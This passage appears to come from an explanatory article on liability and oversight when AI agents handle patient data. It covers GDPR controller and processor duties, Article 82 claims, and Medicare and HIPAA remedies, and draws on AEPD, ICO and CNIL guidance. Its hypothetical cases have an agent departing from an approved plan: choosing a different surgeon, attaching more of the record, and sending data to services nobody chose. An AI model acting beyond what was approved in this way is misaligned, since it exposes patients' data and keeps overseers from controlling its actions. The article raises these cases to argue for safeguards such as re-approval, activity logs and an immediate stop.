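An approved plan needs similar limits. The agent might show a doctor the plan "update the record, then refer to a surgeon", but later choose a different surgeon or attach more of the record. The system should ask for approval again if the recipient or the contents change. AEPD advises users to read the actual recipient, date and attachment before they approve, because a summary can hide important details.

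### Who answers for an error?

Several people and organisations may have contributed to the insurer's refusal in the knee patient's case. The supplier released a new model that was worse at reading scans. The clinic let the agent change the record without a check, and a physician at the insurer signed the refusal without opening the letter.

If the clinic and the insurer are separate companies, each is probably a controller under the GDPR. The AEPD reaches this conclusion in a similar example, in which a clinic's agent automatically sends an insurer data about a patient's treatment costs. The clinic would be responsible for the wrong number, and the insurer for how it decided to refuse. The supplier is normally a processor.

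Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the Berlin patient can claim his full loss from any controller or processor responsible for part of the damage. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. An organisation escapes liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. The patient doesn't have to work out whether the model, the permissions or the signature mattered most, but he still has to show that someone broke the GDPR and that this caused his loss.

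In Boston, the insurer remains responsible to Medicare for its plan's decisions even when another company does part of the work. The patient's quickest remedy is to appeal the refusal. HIPAA gives him no right to sue, although he can complain to the US health department.

The supplier's share of responsibility depends largely on its contract and on what it controlled. The ICO considers suppliers responsible for good governance before they sell an agent, and for making sure that it suits the customer's tasks. The AEPD's ten rules include features that providers should offer, such as adjustable confirmation for high-impact actions, a history of the agent's activity and an immediate stop. Hennis recommends that companies use these features as a checklist when they buy an agent. An insurer that buys an agent without them will find it hard to blame the supplier later if it can't supervise the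 agent.

An agent can also send data to companies that nobody chose. If it sends the patient's letter to an online translation service, that service normally becomes another processor, and the clinic needs a contract with it. The AEPD therefore recommends limiting the agent to a list of approved services.

The physician who signed may have to answer to her employer or licensing board, but the GDPR does not normally treat an employee who follows her employer's instructions as a controller. AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor among the threats that agents create. Blaming her alone would be unfair if the screen hid the scanned letter or the insurer gave her one minute per case. She deserves more of the blame if she had the letter, enough time and the authority to approve the operation.

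Private users have less protection from their own mistakes. AEPD warns that they may be responsible for actions they allowed an agent to take, such as accepting a contract. At work, Hennis explains, employees should use only agents that their organisation has authorised, and the organisation is responsible for its clients' and patients' data. If a nurse connects patient files to her personal AI account, the clinic may not find out until something goes wrong.

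CIANum and CNIL note that a person may struggle to learn which agent collected a piece of information, where the system stored it and which organisation must correct it. The refusal letter should therefore give patients one office to contact about both the decision and the record. That office will need the log to find out who changed eight weeks to three in the record.
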